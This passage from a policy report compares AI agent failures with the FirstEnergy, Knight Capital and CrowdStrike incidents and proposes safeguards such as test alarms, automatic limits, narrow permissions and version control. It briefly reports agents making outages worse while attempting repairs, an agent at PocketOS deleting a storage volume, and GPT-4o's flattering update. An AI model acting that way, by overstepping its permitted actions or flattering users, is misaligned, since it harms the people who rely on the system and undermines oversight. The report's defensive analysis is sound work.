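A crash is hard to miss, but a model's mistaken summary of an outage report reads as smoothly as a correct one. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the fluent explanations that come with a model's advice make the advice more credible. This difference weakens the analogy with CrowdStrike, whose customers soon knew that their computers were down, and strengthens the analogy with FirstEnergy, whose operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

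A plausible error is harder to detect than a frozen alarm. A simple monitor could have detected FirstEnergy's stalled alarms, but no equally simple monitor can detect a wrong summary.

A model's errors may also vary from run to run, which makes them harder to catch in testing. One test computer would have exposed CrowdStrike's faulty file, but if a model makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 attempts, a hundred tests will miss it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). The race condition in FirstEnergy's alarm program was similarly hard to catch because it depended on rare timing. But a mistake that varies is also less likely to affect every user at once, so the precedents are a weaker guide to how widely a model's errors would spread.

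Rabanser and colleagues point out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different patterns. If a model always fails the same tasks, engineers can study those tasks and build guardrails around them, but they can't do this if it fails different tasks each time. GPT-5's results suggest that real models fail some tasks consistently and others only some of the time.

The last difference is that a model's mistakes are usually harder to repair. A single patch removed the defect in GE's alarm program. An engineer usually can't remove a model's tendency to make a certain mistake by correcting one line, because the tendency arises from billions of numbers that training adjusted together. A developer can retrain the model, change its instructions or filter its output, but each fix may leave part of the problem or create a new one, as OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did.

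This makes the precedents an overly optimistic guide to what happens after an accident. It matters less for the first accident, because in all three cases the permanent fix came after the harm. A limit on Knight's router would have worked even if nobody knew about Power Peg, and a limit on an agent's spending can work even if nobody understands why the agent overspent.

### Fast improvement

Models are improving so quickly that findings about their errors may soon be out of date. METR reported in January 2026 that time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete at a given success rate, had grown about sixfold in nine months. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons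 have grown at similar rates.

The calculation above put the 99% horizon at about 1/207 of the 50% horizon. At sixfold growth every nine months, closing that gap would take about 27 months. The model would then complete 99 times in 100 a job that it now completes half the time.

Rabanser and colleagues are less hopeful. They found that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of new models, with moderate progress on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly reliable, but say current models are far from that.

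The two findings are compatible because they are based on different measures. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, so an agent can become much more useful without scoring better. METR's trend better indicates whether errors are becoming rarer on a fixed set of tasks, while consistency is more relevant to whether tests will expose the remaining errors.

Improvement also changes what people ask models to do. If an agent becomes ten times as reliable and its owner gives it a hundred times as many jobs, it will make ten times as many errors. Owners are likely to give a better agent more authority and check it less. The objection would hold if reliability improved faster than exposure grew, but nobody publishes the figures needed to compare them.

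### Whether an agent would have noticed

An agent in FirstEnergy's control room could have read the alarm log, the flat charts and notes of every phone call together. At Knight, an agent could have read all 97 e-mails and looked up Power Peg in the old code before the market opened. Current models do these things well, and either agent might have prevented a disaster.

Whether an AI model mentions a serious problem depends partly on its instructions. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each containing a lung nodule and something more urgent, such as a collapsed lung that was compressing the heart. When told to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the urgent one almost every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8% of cases, and Claude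 Haiku 4.5, which had the highest rate of the four, mentioned it in 53%.

Shin, the only author, used constructed cases and relied mostly on other models to judge the answers. Newer models have replaced those he tested, and one flagship model in his wider set of seven kept reporting the dangers whatever its task. The models also overlooked fewer hazards in driving scenarios than in other settings. People, too, can overlook things outside their task. In an earlier experiment that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had added to it.

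In a test of 24 scenarios, Shin found that a separate model with open-ended instructions caught every finding that the narrowly instructed model had left out. This suggests that an agent Knight had told to route orders might have ignored the e-mails, but one told to look for anything strange would probably have flagged them.

An agent might also take the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong, as FirstEnergy's operators did. Automation researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice from a machine, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies this distinction to models that audit software, and examines whether they rely too much on another program's assurance that the code is safe.

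The objection is a good reason to add an agent that reads and warns. Such an agent has little authority, so it can do little direct harm. It doesn't follow that an agent should also have the power to act on what it notices.

### Agents as first responders

Some engineers want agents to have that power. Boris Tane, who founded a company based on the idea, proposes that agents respond first when software fails. They would investigate each alert, fix what they could and call a person only for new kinds of problems. Because an agent can work at any hour and read thousands of log entries in seconds, it could end many small outages before a person responded.

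Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about those that are too complex for them. Tane assumes that agents will recognise such an incident and call for help, but Hochstein expects that they will sometimes try to fix it and make it worse. The people who then step in have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, and may have to counteract agents that are still attempting repairs.

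Hochstein argues that a system able to handle more situations has to be more complex, which makes its behaviour harder to understand when it goes wrong. He thinks better models could make this worse, because they may become more capable without becoming more like people. Engineers can usually guess what a colleague has tried, but may not be able to do so for an agent.

His argument is a forecast, and he does not say how often agents misjudge their own limits. One of his main examples, the attack on Hugging Face, is also a poor fit here because it was not an ordinary error. Knight, whose staff spread the fault by trying to repair it, is a better precedent.

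The people at Knight did no better than Hochstein expects of the agents, which also supports part of Tane's case. But they knew what they had just changed, and they could stop to reconsider. An agent can make dozens of changes in the time a person needs to make one. The most important question is whether agents can tell a new problem from a familiar one. Rabanser and colleagues found that models' stated confidence had come to match their average success rate more closely. Models had also become better at telling which particular tasks they would fail on the airline test, but not noticeably better on GAIA.

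### People make mistakes too

Human operators also delete the wrong database, so it is fairer to compare AI models with them than with a perfect operator. An agent that wrecks a live system once in 10,000 repairs may be safer than the engineer it replaces. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes a similar point about tests: people also become less reliable as tasks get longer and harder, so a model could match them without ever reaching a fixed success rate.

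The comparison depends heavily on which people it includes. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which discusses the same analysis, includes a version that assumes well-motivated people do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks as those METR hired. In that version, Claude Opus 4.5 matched people only on tasks of up to about 36 minutes. The author still expected models to reach human level by late 2026.

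The objection is a strong reply to anyone who would ban agents because they make mistakes. It doesn't refute the argument from precedent, because premise 1 applies to people as well. It would also be dangerous to let a person send unlimited orders to the stock market.

Comparing error rates also leaves out the checks around the work. Organisations have spent decades learning how people fail, and have built their checks to match. Suppose that a person errs once in 100 decisions and existing checks catch 99% of those errors. A model errs once in 1,000, but in unfamiliar ways, so the same checks catch only 80%:

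Person: 1/100 × 1% = 1 in 10,000

Model: 1/1,000 × 20% = 1 in 5,000

In a hypothetical case, an AI model makes a tenth as many errors as the process it replaces, but twice as many errors get past the company's checks. The company could improve the result by redesigning those checks. But if it compares only the error rates before checking, it could replace a safer arrangement with a more dangerous one.

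### How well people review the output

Recent research suggests that human review is often a weak check on a model's output, though many organisations cite it in response to worries about models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

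Programmers and other agent users have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising agents checked a lot but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though they caught far more defects on some than on others. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small errors with large effects. A new display of the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

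Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its users before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most commands are harmless.

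A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic used these results to justify a product change, so independent researchers should repeat the test. They should also count how many safe commands the testers and the classifier each blocked, because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

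If people and the classifier missed commands independently, using both would let through about 9.5%, compared with 11% for the classifier alone, so adding a person would help very little. But Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, presumably because they read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

This evidence supports premise 4 in part, because a human reviewer can be formally in place and still stop very little, as happened with the $2 million limit on Knight's account. But companies are building automatic checks that seem to work much better, so the premise could become less true.

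### Different mistakes in different places

Because a model's answers vary, a thousand copies may make different mistakes that may never combine to cause a disaster. This variation would matter a great deal in any system that can absorb a few failures at a time.

Suppose that ten control rooms share a grid that fails only if at least five of them make a serious error on the same day. If each room has its own staff, who independently make such an error on 2% of days, the chance of the grid failing on a given day is less than one in a million. Now suppose that one model runs all ten rooms and makes a serious error on 1% of days, always in every room at once. The grid then fails on one day in 100, more than 10,000 times as often as before, even though the model errs half as often as the staff in any one room.

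Staff with the same training may misjudge the same heatwave, and copies of a model don't always agree. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises earlier theoretical work in which institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between errors in four small open models that answered two-option questions. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors, the correlation was about 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

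They convert a correlation *ρ* into the number of independent forecasters that *N* agents are worth:

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.68 between them, ten copies of one model are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. A thousand copies are equivalent to only about 1.5, and ten agents from different models to about 2.2. The researchers traced much of the correlation to *preference optimisation*, the training stage that teaches a model which answers people prefer. In one pair of larger models, that stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75.

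These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday work. The questions came from a collection about common misconceptions, which push every model towards the same wrong answer. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave and on which models and questions they include. People answering independently would also agree on easy questions and fail together on hard ones.

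The objection is partly right, because an error that depends on chance will seldom hit every user at once as the CrowdStrike file did. But that randomness doesn't protect users when the provider changes the model itself. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter people everywhere in the same week.

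## What the three cases recommend before a model is put in such a position

Suppose a control room receives 2,000 alarms a day, or one every 43 seconds, and its owner installs a language model to hide the unimportant ones. Nobody can attend properly to that many alarms, so the model might help the operators do their job better. But it would also be in the same position as FirstEnergy's alarm program, because the operators would have no reason to look for an alarm it failed to show.

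Assume that the model wrongly hides one alarm in 10,000:

2,000 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 73 alarms a year

Assume also that the operators have a list of every alarm, produced without the model. If they read it every day and miss one in 100 of the wrongly hidden alarms, 0.73 alarms a year go unseen. If they stop reading it, all 73 go unseen. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so no test of the model alone would detect the difference.

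The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies describe this danger in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies warn that operators who rely too much on AI may miss critical safety information when the AI misses it.

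The operators have an understandable reason to stop reading the list. Reading it takes almost three hours a day at five seconds an alarm, and the owner bought the model to save them that work. Skipping the list one day in ten would raise unseen alarms to about eight a year.

The owner might use a second model to check the first, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody has measured this for hidden alarms, but if the errors were as closely correlated as those Begin and colleagues studied, a copy of the first model would miss roughly 68% of the alarms the first had wrongly hidden, and a different model would miss roughly 40%.

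| Who checks the hidden alarms | Wrongly hidden alarms that go unseen in a year |
|---|---|
| Operators, every day | 0.73 |
| Operators, nine days in ten | 8 |
| A different model | 29 |
| Another copy of the same model | 50 |
| Nobody | 73 |

Letting the most serious alarms bypass the model would take less work. Engineers could write a simple rule that always shows certain alarms, such as the loss of a main transmission line. The model could then hide only alarms that the engineers considered less important. If the rule covered 40 alarms a day, operators could read them all in under four minutes. This would have worked well on the afternoon of the blackout, when the most important events were the loss of three main lines. It would work less well for a dangerous combination of minor alarms, which the engineers may not have thought to include in the rule.

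### Checking that the model is right

The alarm monitor that grid operators now need would detect if a model filtering alarms stopped running, but not if it was hiding the wrong ones. To detect that, engineers have to test the model with alarms whose correct treatment they already know.

Suppose they mix 100 test alarms a day, all of which the model should show, into the real ones. If an update raises the model's error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, one day's tests have a 63% chance of exposing the problem (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and three days' tests have a 95% chance. But if the error rate only doubles, to two in 10,000, each day's tests have a 2% chance of catching a mistake. The model would wrongly hide 146 alarms a year instead of 73, and the tests would very likely show nothing unusual for weeks.

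Test alarms are therefore useful for detecting that something has broken, but they don't measure well how good the model is. They also cover only the kinds of alarm somebody thought of. CrowdStrike's tests missed the field that caused the crash, and a set of test alarms could easily have a similar gap. Engineers should change the tests often and take some of them from real incidents.

Another way to find unexpected mistakes is to check a random sample of what the model hides. If it hides 1,800 alarms a day and somebody looks at 100 of them, that person will find about four of the 73 wrongly hidden alarms in a year:

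73 × 100 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 4

This would recover very few alarms, but each would point to a mistake the model had made in real work, possibly of a kind the tests didn't cover.

### Comparing what comes out with what went in

Knight could have stopped its router by comparing the orders leaving it with those entering it. The same method works for a model when ordinary software can count what it handles. Every alarm that enters the filter should appear either on the operators' screen or in a record of hidden alarms, and the two totals should add up to 2,000. An agent that issues refunds should never return more than the customer paid or refund the same order twice.

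These checks take little effort and don't depend on another model's judgement, but they don't show whether a decision was right. If the filter wrongly hid an alarm, the alarm would still be in the record of hidden alarms, so the totals would match.

Free text is much harder to check. If a model summarises outage reports, as Genie does in California, software can confirm that the summary mentions every line in the reports, but can't easily confirm that it describes each line correctly. Engineers could reduce the problem by making the model fill in a form with each line's name, status and expected return to service, which software could compare with other records. The engineers would then have to read carefully only what didn't fit the form, although a language model is less necessary when more of the job fits a form.

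Programs that calculate flows on the grid are easier to check than a model's summary, because they produce numbers. NERC's standard requires transmission companies to have procedures for judging the quality of these results. NERC suggests criteria such as how far the results differ from live measurements and whether the calculation settled on a solution. A summary has no comparable measure of error. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as voltage readings, temperature sensors and their own senses. This is good advice when a model describes something measurable, such as a hot transformer, but it won't help much with a summary of next week's maintenance.

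### Stopping it automatically

An agent that acts on live systems needs limits that stop it without waiting for a person, and the limits must be in software that the agent can't change. Suitable limits include caps on hourly spending and on the number of files it can delete.

A limit on an agent's actions also has to count requests, not just completed actions. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but the SEC found that these left out outstanding orders. Similarly, if software limits an agent to ten deletions but counts only completed ones, the agent might request a thousand before the tenth finishes.

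The owner must also decide what should happen when the model stops. To be safe, an order router should send no orders, but an alarm filter should show every alarm, because an empty screen would leave operators without warnings, as the silent alarms did in the blackout.

Some problems won't trigger any limit, so a named person on shift should also have the authority to disconnect the model without asking a manager. CISA advises infrastructure companies to agree with their suppliers on when AI features can be switched off, and to keep control of the switch themselves.

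A rule made in advance spares that person a difficult judgement. For example, the control room might disconnect the filter whenever the filter misses a test alarm. With 100 tests a day and the usual error rate of one in 10,000, this would happen needlessly on about 1% of days, or three or four times a year, which seems tolerable. If it happened every week, people would probably start ignoring the rule, much as Goldman's staff lifted the blocks on the firm's orders.

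Automatic limits are not enough when the harm has no obvious quantity. A chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice to a thousand people would not trigger a limit on spending or file deletions. An agent can also do all its damage in one permitted action, as the agent at PocketOS did when it deleted a storage volume. Limits on quantity need to be combined with limits on which actions the agent can take.

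### Taking away what the model does not need

Knight could have deleted Power Peg, but nobody can delete an unused ability from a language model in the same way, because its abilities aren't stored in separate pieces of code. A model that a company uses only to sort invoices can still write database commands, though the company can refuse it access to the database.

Permissions are therefore the closest equivalent to unused code. An agent should have a key that works only for its current task and then expires, and any other key it might find should be just as limited. For control systems, CISA recommends that the control network send data out to the AI without giving the AI standing access back in. A model that only receives copies of readings can't open a circuit breaker.

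CISA also recommends recording what an AI system does under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. This would help settle disputes like the one over Kiro and make permissions that the system never uses easier to notice.

Permissions tend to accumulate because someone gives an agent extra access for an urgent job and nobody removes it afterwards. A company also needs to retest the tasks its agent rarely performs, just as Knight needed to retest its unused code, because a change to the agent's tools or instructions may break a task months before anyone asks for it.

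Narrow permissions can't prevent mistakes in the job itself. An agent that repairs databases has to be able to change them, and it can use that permission badly. Checking identities doesn't help either. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes newer NSA guidance for defence-related systems, in which software continuously verifies users, devices and communications. Those checks defend against intruders, but an authorised agent that misreads a request would still pass them.

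### New versions on the customer's schedule

CrowdStrike's customers could delay new code but not the data file that crashed their computers. A company that uses a model through an online service may be in a similar position, because the provider can change the model's behavior without changing anything on the company's machines.

Rules for managing changes can miss a change in a model's behaviour. NERC's security standard CIP-010 requires power companies to keep a baseline, a record of how a system is configured, and to control changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a supplier can update a model and alter its behaviour without changing the baseline. The company would have followed its procedure and still not know that the model had changed.

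The best protection is a contract that lets the customer stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. For the alarm filter, the control room could run both versions side by side for a week and hide the new version's results from the operators. Both would process the same 14,000 alarms. If they disagreed on 1%, staff would have 140 cases to examine, or 20 a day. Mistakes that both versions made would not appear among the disagreements, so the control room would still need its test alarms.

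What the customer checks for also matters. As CrowdStrike widens a release, it now checks for crashes, sudden increases in false detections and slow performance. Those checks suit security software, but they could miss an alarm filter's most dangerous mistake, which is to hide an alarm. That mistake causes no crash and makes the operators' screens look calmer. OpenAI's trial of the flattering update to GPT-4o had the same weakness and missed the problem because the first users liked the update.

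Providers retire old versions, so a customer can usually postpone an update but not refuse it indefinitely. CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their products can run on the customer's own premises, or without a constant connection to the supplier. A company that runs its own copy of a model decides when to replace it, but has to maintain the computers and may have to use a less capable model. CISA also wants suppliers to tell customers when they discover that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This would help even customers who can't choose their version.

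### Working without the model

An owner should be able to turn a model off when something goes wrong and keep operating without it. CISA recommends that infrastructure companies set performance thresholds below which they return to non-AI systems, and that they be able to switch any process using AI back to traditional automation or manual control.

This may be hard for the alarm filter, even though the full list of alarms still exists. After five years with the filter, the control room may have fewer operators, and some of them may never have worked with 2,000 alarms a day. CISA lists this loss of skill among the risks of relying on AI.

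The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, relays a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Only 15% of respondents said that their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure comes from a report by an industry coalition that wants Congress and the administration to make resilience a priority. It concerns manual operation in general, which is much harder than working without an alarm filter, and 48 hours is about twice as long as Microsoft's e-mail outage in November 2026. Still, it suggests that organisations with a written plan to "go manual" may not be able to carry it out.

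The obvious remedy is practice. Switching off the control room's filter for one eight-hour shift a month would remove the filter's benefit for 96 hours a year, about 1% of the time. With five crews, each would practise two or three times a year. The exercise would also show whether the operators still knew what to do with the full list.

Agents that repair systems may depend on the systems they are supposed to repair. An agent that runs in a company's cloud account can't fix that account if nobody can log in to it, and CrowdStrike's normal channel for corrections couldn't reach computers that crashed before they could connect. The company needs another way in that people can use without the agent. It also needs backups that can't be deleted with the agent's credentials.

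### What is advice and what is binding

CISA's guidance covers most of these safeguards. The agency writes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. It expects language models to be used mostly in business networks, perhaps on data exported from the control system, and simpler predictive models to be used closer to the equipment.

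An alarm filter effectively makes a safety decision when it hides an alarm, because operators can't act on an alarm they don't see. This is debatable, since the filter doesn't operate equipment and its owner could say that it only helps operators concentrate. Still, the sensible reading of the advice is that a language model shouldn't make the final decision about which serious alarms people see.

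The document has a weakness that bears directly on this example. Its fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures lists only one risk, that the company might replace equipment too early. Missing an imminent failure is the more serious mistake, and the company would discover it only when the generator broke down. The assessment does require reliable detection, and missing many failures would eventually make its target of 25% less downtime harder to meet. Elsewhere, CISA does tell companies to work out how many false negatives to expect.

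The document states that all of this is voluntary. The binding rules for US power companies are NERC's reliability standards, which the federal energy regulator enforces. According to Energy Central, an industry website, almost all of NERC's security standards predate generative AI and neither encourage nor discourage its use.

The rule about alarm monitors is binding, but it covers only failures of the alarm processor. A model that runs smoothly while hiding one alarm in 10,000 probably wouldn't count as such a failure, even if the model is part of the alarm processor. The evidence a company can offer is also fairly undemanding, and under NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)* could include operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications. A specification can show that a monitor exists, but not that a model is still hiding the right alarms, which requires test results.

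Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that by August 2026 no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal inquiry. It is also unsettled whether a company that breaks a reliability standard because of an AI system's decision faces the same penalties as it would for a person's. The penalties should be the same, because a lighter one would reward companies for replacing people with models where mistakes do the most harm.

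Brokers face a stricter rule, the Market Access Rule, which applies no matter who or what produces an order. A broker therefore can't avoid it by replacing a router like Knight's with an AI agent, and rules written this way don't need updating for each new technology.

### Why capability thresholds miss this risk

The largest AI developers have their own safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These rely heavily on *capability thresholds*, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, such as help people make biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to add protection.

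Thresholds of this kind can't measure the risk from the alarm filter, because filtering alarms requires no dangerous ability. FirstEnergy's alarm program could only sort messages and make a sound. The same model would get the same score on every capability test whether it was used to write advertising copy or to filter alarms.

A small, cheap model is less likely than a large one to reach any of the thresholds, but it is also likely to make more mistakes. A utility that chose it because it looked safer by the developer's measure could end up with more hidden alarms.

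This is only a minor criticism of the frameworks, which are meant to address misuse and models that become dangerous in themselves. A developer often can't know where its customers have put a model, let alone whether the operators still read an independent list. A utility would be wrong to treat a model's clearance under such a framework as evidence that it is safe to put in a control room.

A framework that did cover the risk would have to start from how a system is used. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, is developing one called SAFERai.power. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, it will classify AI systems by how they are used, how independently they act and how they can fail, and will include an open-source toolkit for assessing them. Those categories are close to what this report means by position. The founding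 members include NERC and the grid coordinators MISO and PJM, both of which were involved in the 2003 blackout. This initiative is voluntary too, and its value will depend on whether utilities reject any systems because of it.

### Leaving it to the operators

There is a good case for letting each company decide how to protect its own models. Its engineers know which alarms matter and which systems can safely stop for an hour. A detailed rule might require a safeguard that soon becomes obsolete. Regulators can also be very slow. Operators had no binding requirement for alarm monitors until more than fourteen years after the blackout, and a similar delay for language models would mean a rule around 2040. Like Knight, companies also have their own reasons to avoid disasters.

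The three cases count against relying on this. Most of the people who lost power in the blackout weren't FirstEnergy's customers, and Knight had strong incentives to be careful but still didn't see the gap in its controls.

Customers also depend on information that only the provider has. A utility can test its alarm filter, but the provider has to tell it about a model change planned for Tuesday or missing alarms reported by other customers.

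Regulators should probably require certain results and let companies choose how to achieve them. Where a failure would mostly harm outsiders, a rule could require that serious alarms reach people without passing through a model, that an automatic limit can stop any agent with access to live equipment, and that the customer learns about a new version before it takes effect. A regulator doesn't need to understand how a language model works to require any of these.

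Someone outside the company should also look for gaps. After Knight's loss, its settlement with the SEC required it to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed software, how it responded to incidents and whether its capital limits could block orders automatically. A utility could commission the same kind of review before it connects a model to its control room, for much less than an accident would cost.

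### What the safeguards cost in speed

CrowdStrike designed its detection rules to respond to new threats "at operational speed", and releasing them in stages slows that response. Human approval also causes delay, but most of the other safeguards do not. Test alarms and matching totals can run alongside the model, and an agent with fewer permissions is no slower at its proper job.

For the alarm filter, a week of testing is easy to justify. Suppose that a new version would halve the number of wrongly hidden alarms, from 73 a year to 36.5. Waiting a week for it costs about 0.7 alarms:

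36.5 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.7

Now suppose that one update in 50 has a serious fault that makes the model hide 1% of alarms wrongly, and that without a trial it takes a week to notice. The fault would hide 140 alarms, so skipping the trial costs an average of 2.8 alarms per update:

14,000 × 1% ÷ 50 = 2.8

On these figures, testing prevents about four times as much harm as it causes. That ratio would fall if the old version had a serious fault, because each week of waiting would then do more harm.

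Human approval can take far longer. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes more than four hours, and the person will probably stop paying attention long before the end. If only ten of those actions are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or disconnecting equipment, approving just those takes five minutes. The agent keeps nearly all its speed, and the reviewer can realistically read each request.

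Urgent updates need a faster route, which people should agree on in advance. It could shorten each stage to a few minutes without removing any. The customer should record every use of the fast route and review it afterwards. Otherwise staff will find that calling an update urgent is the easiest way to avoid the wait, and after a year most updates may be labelled urgent.
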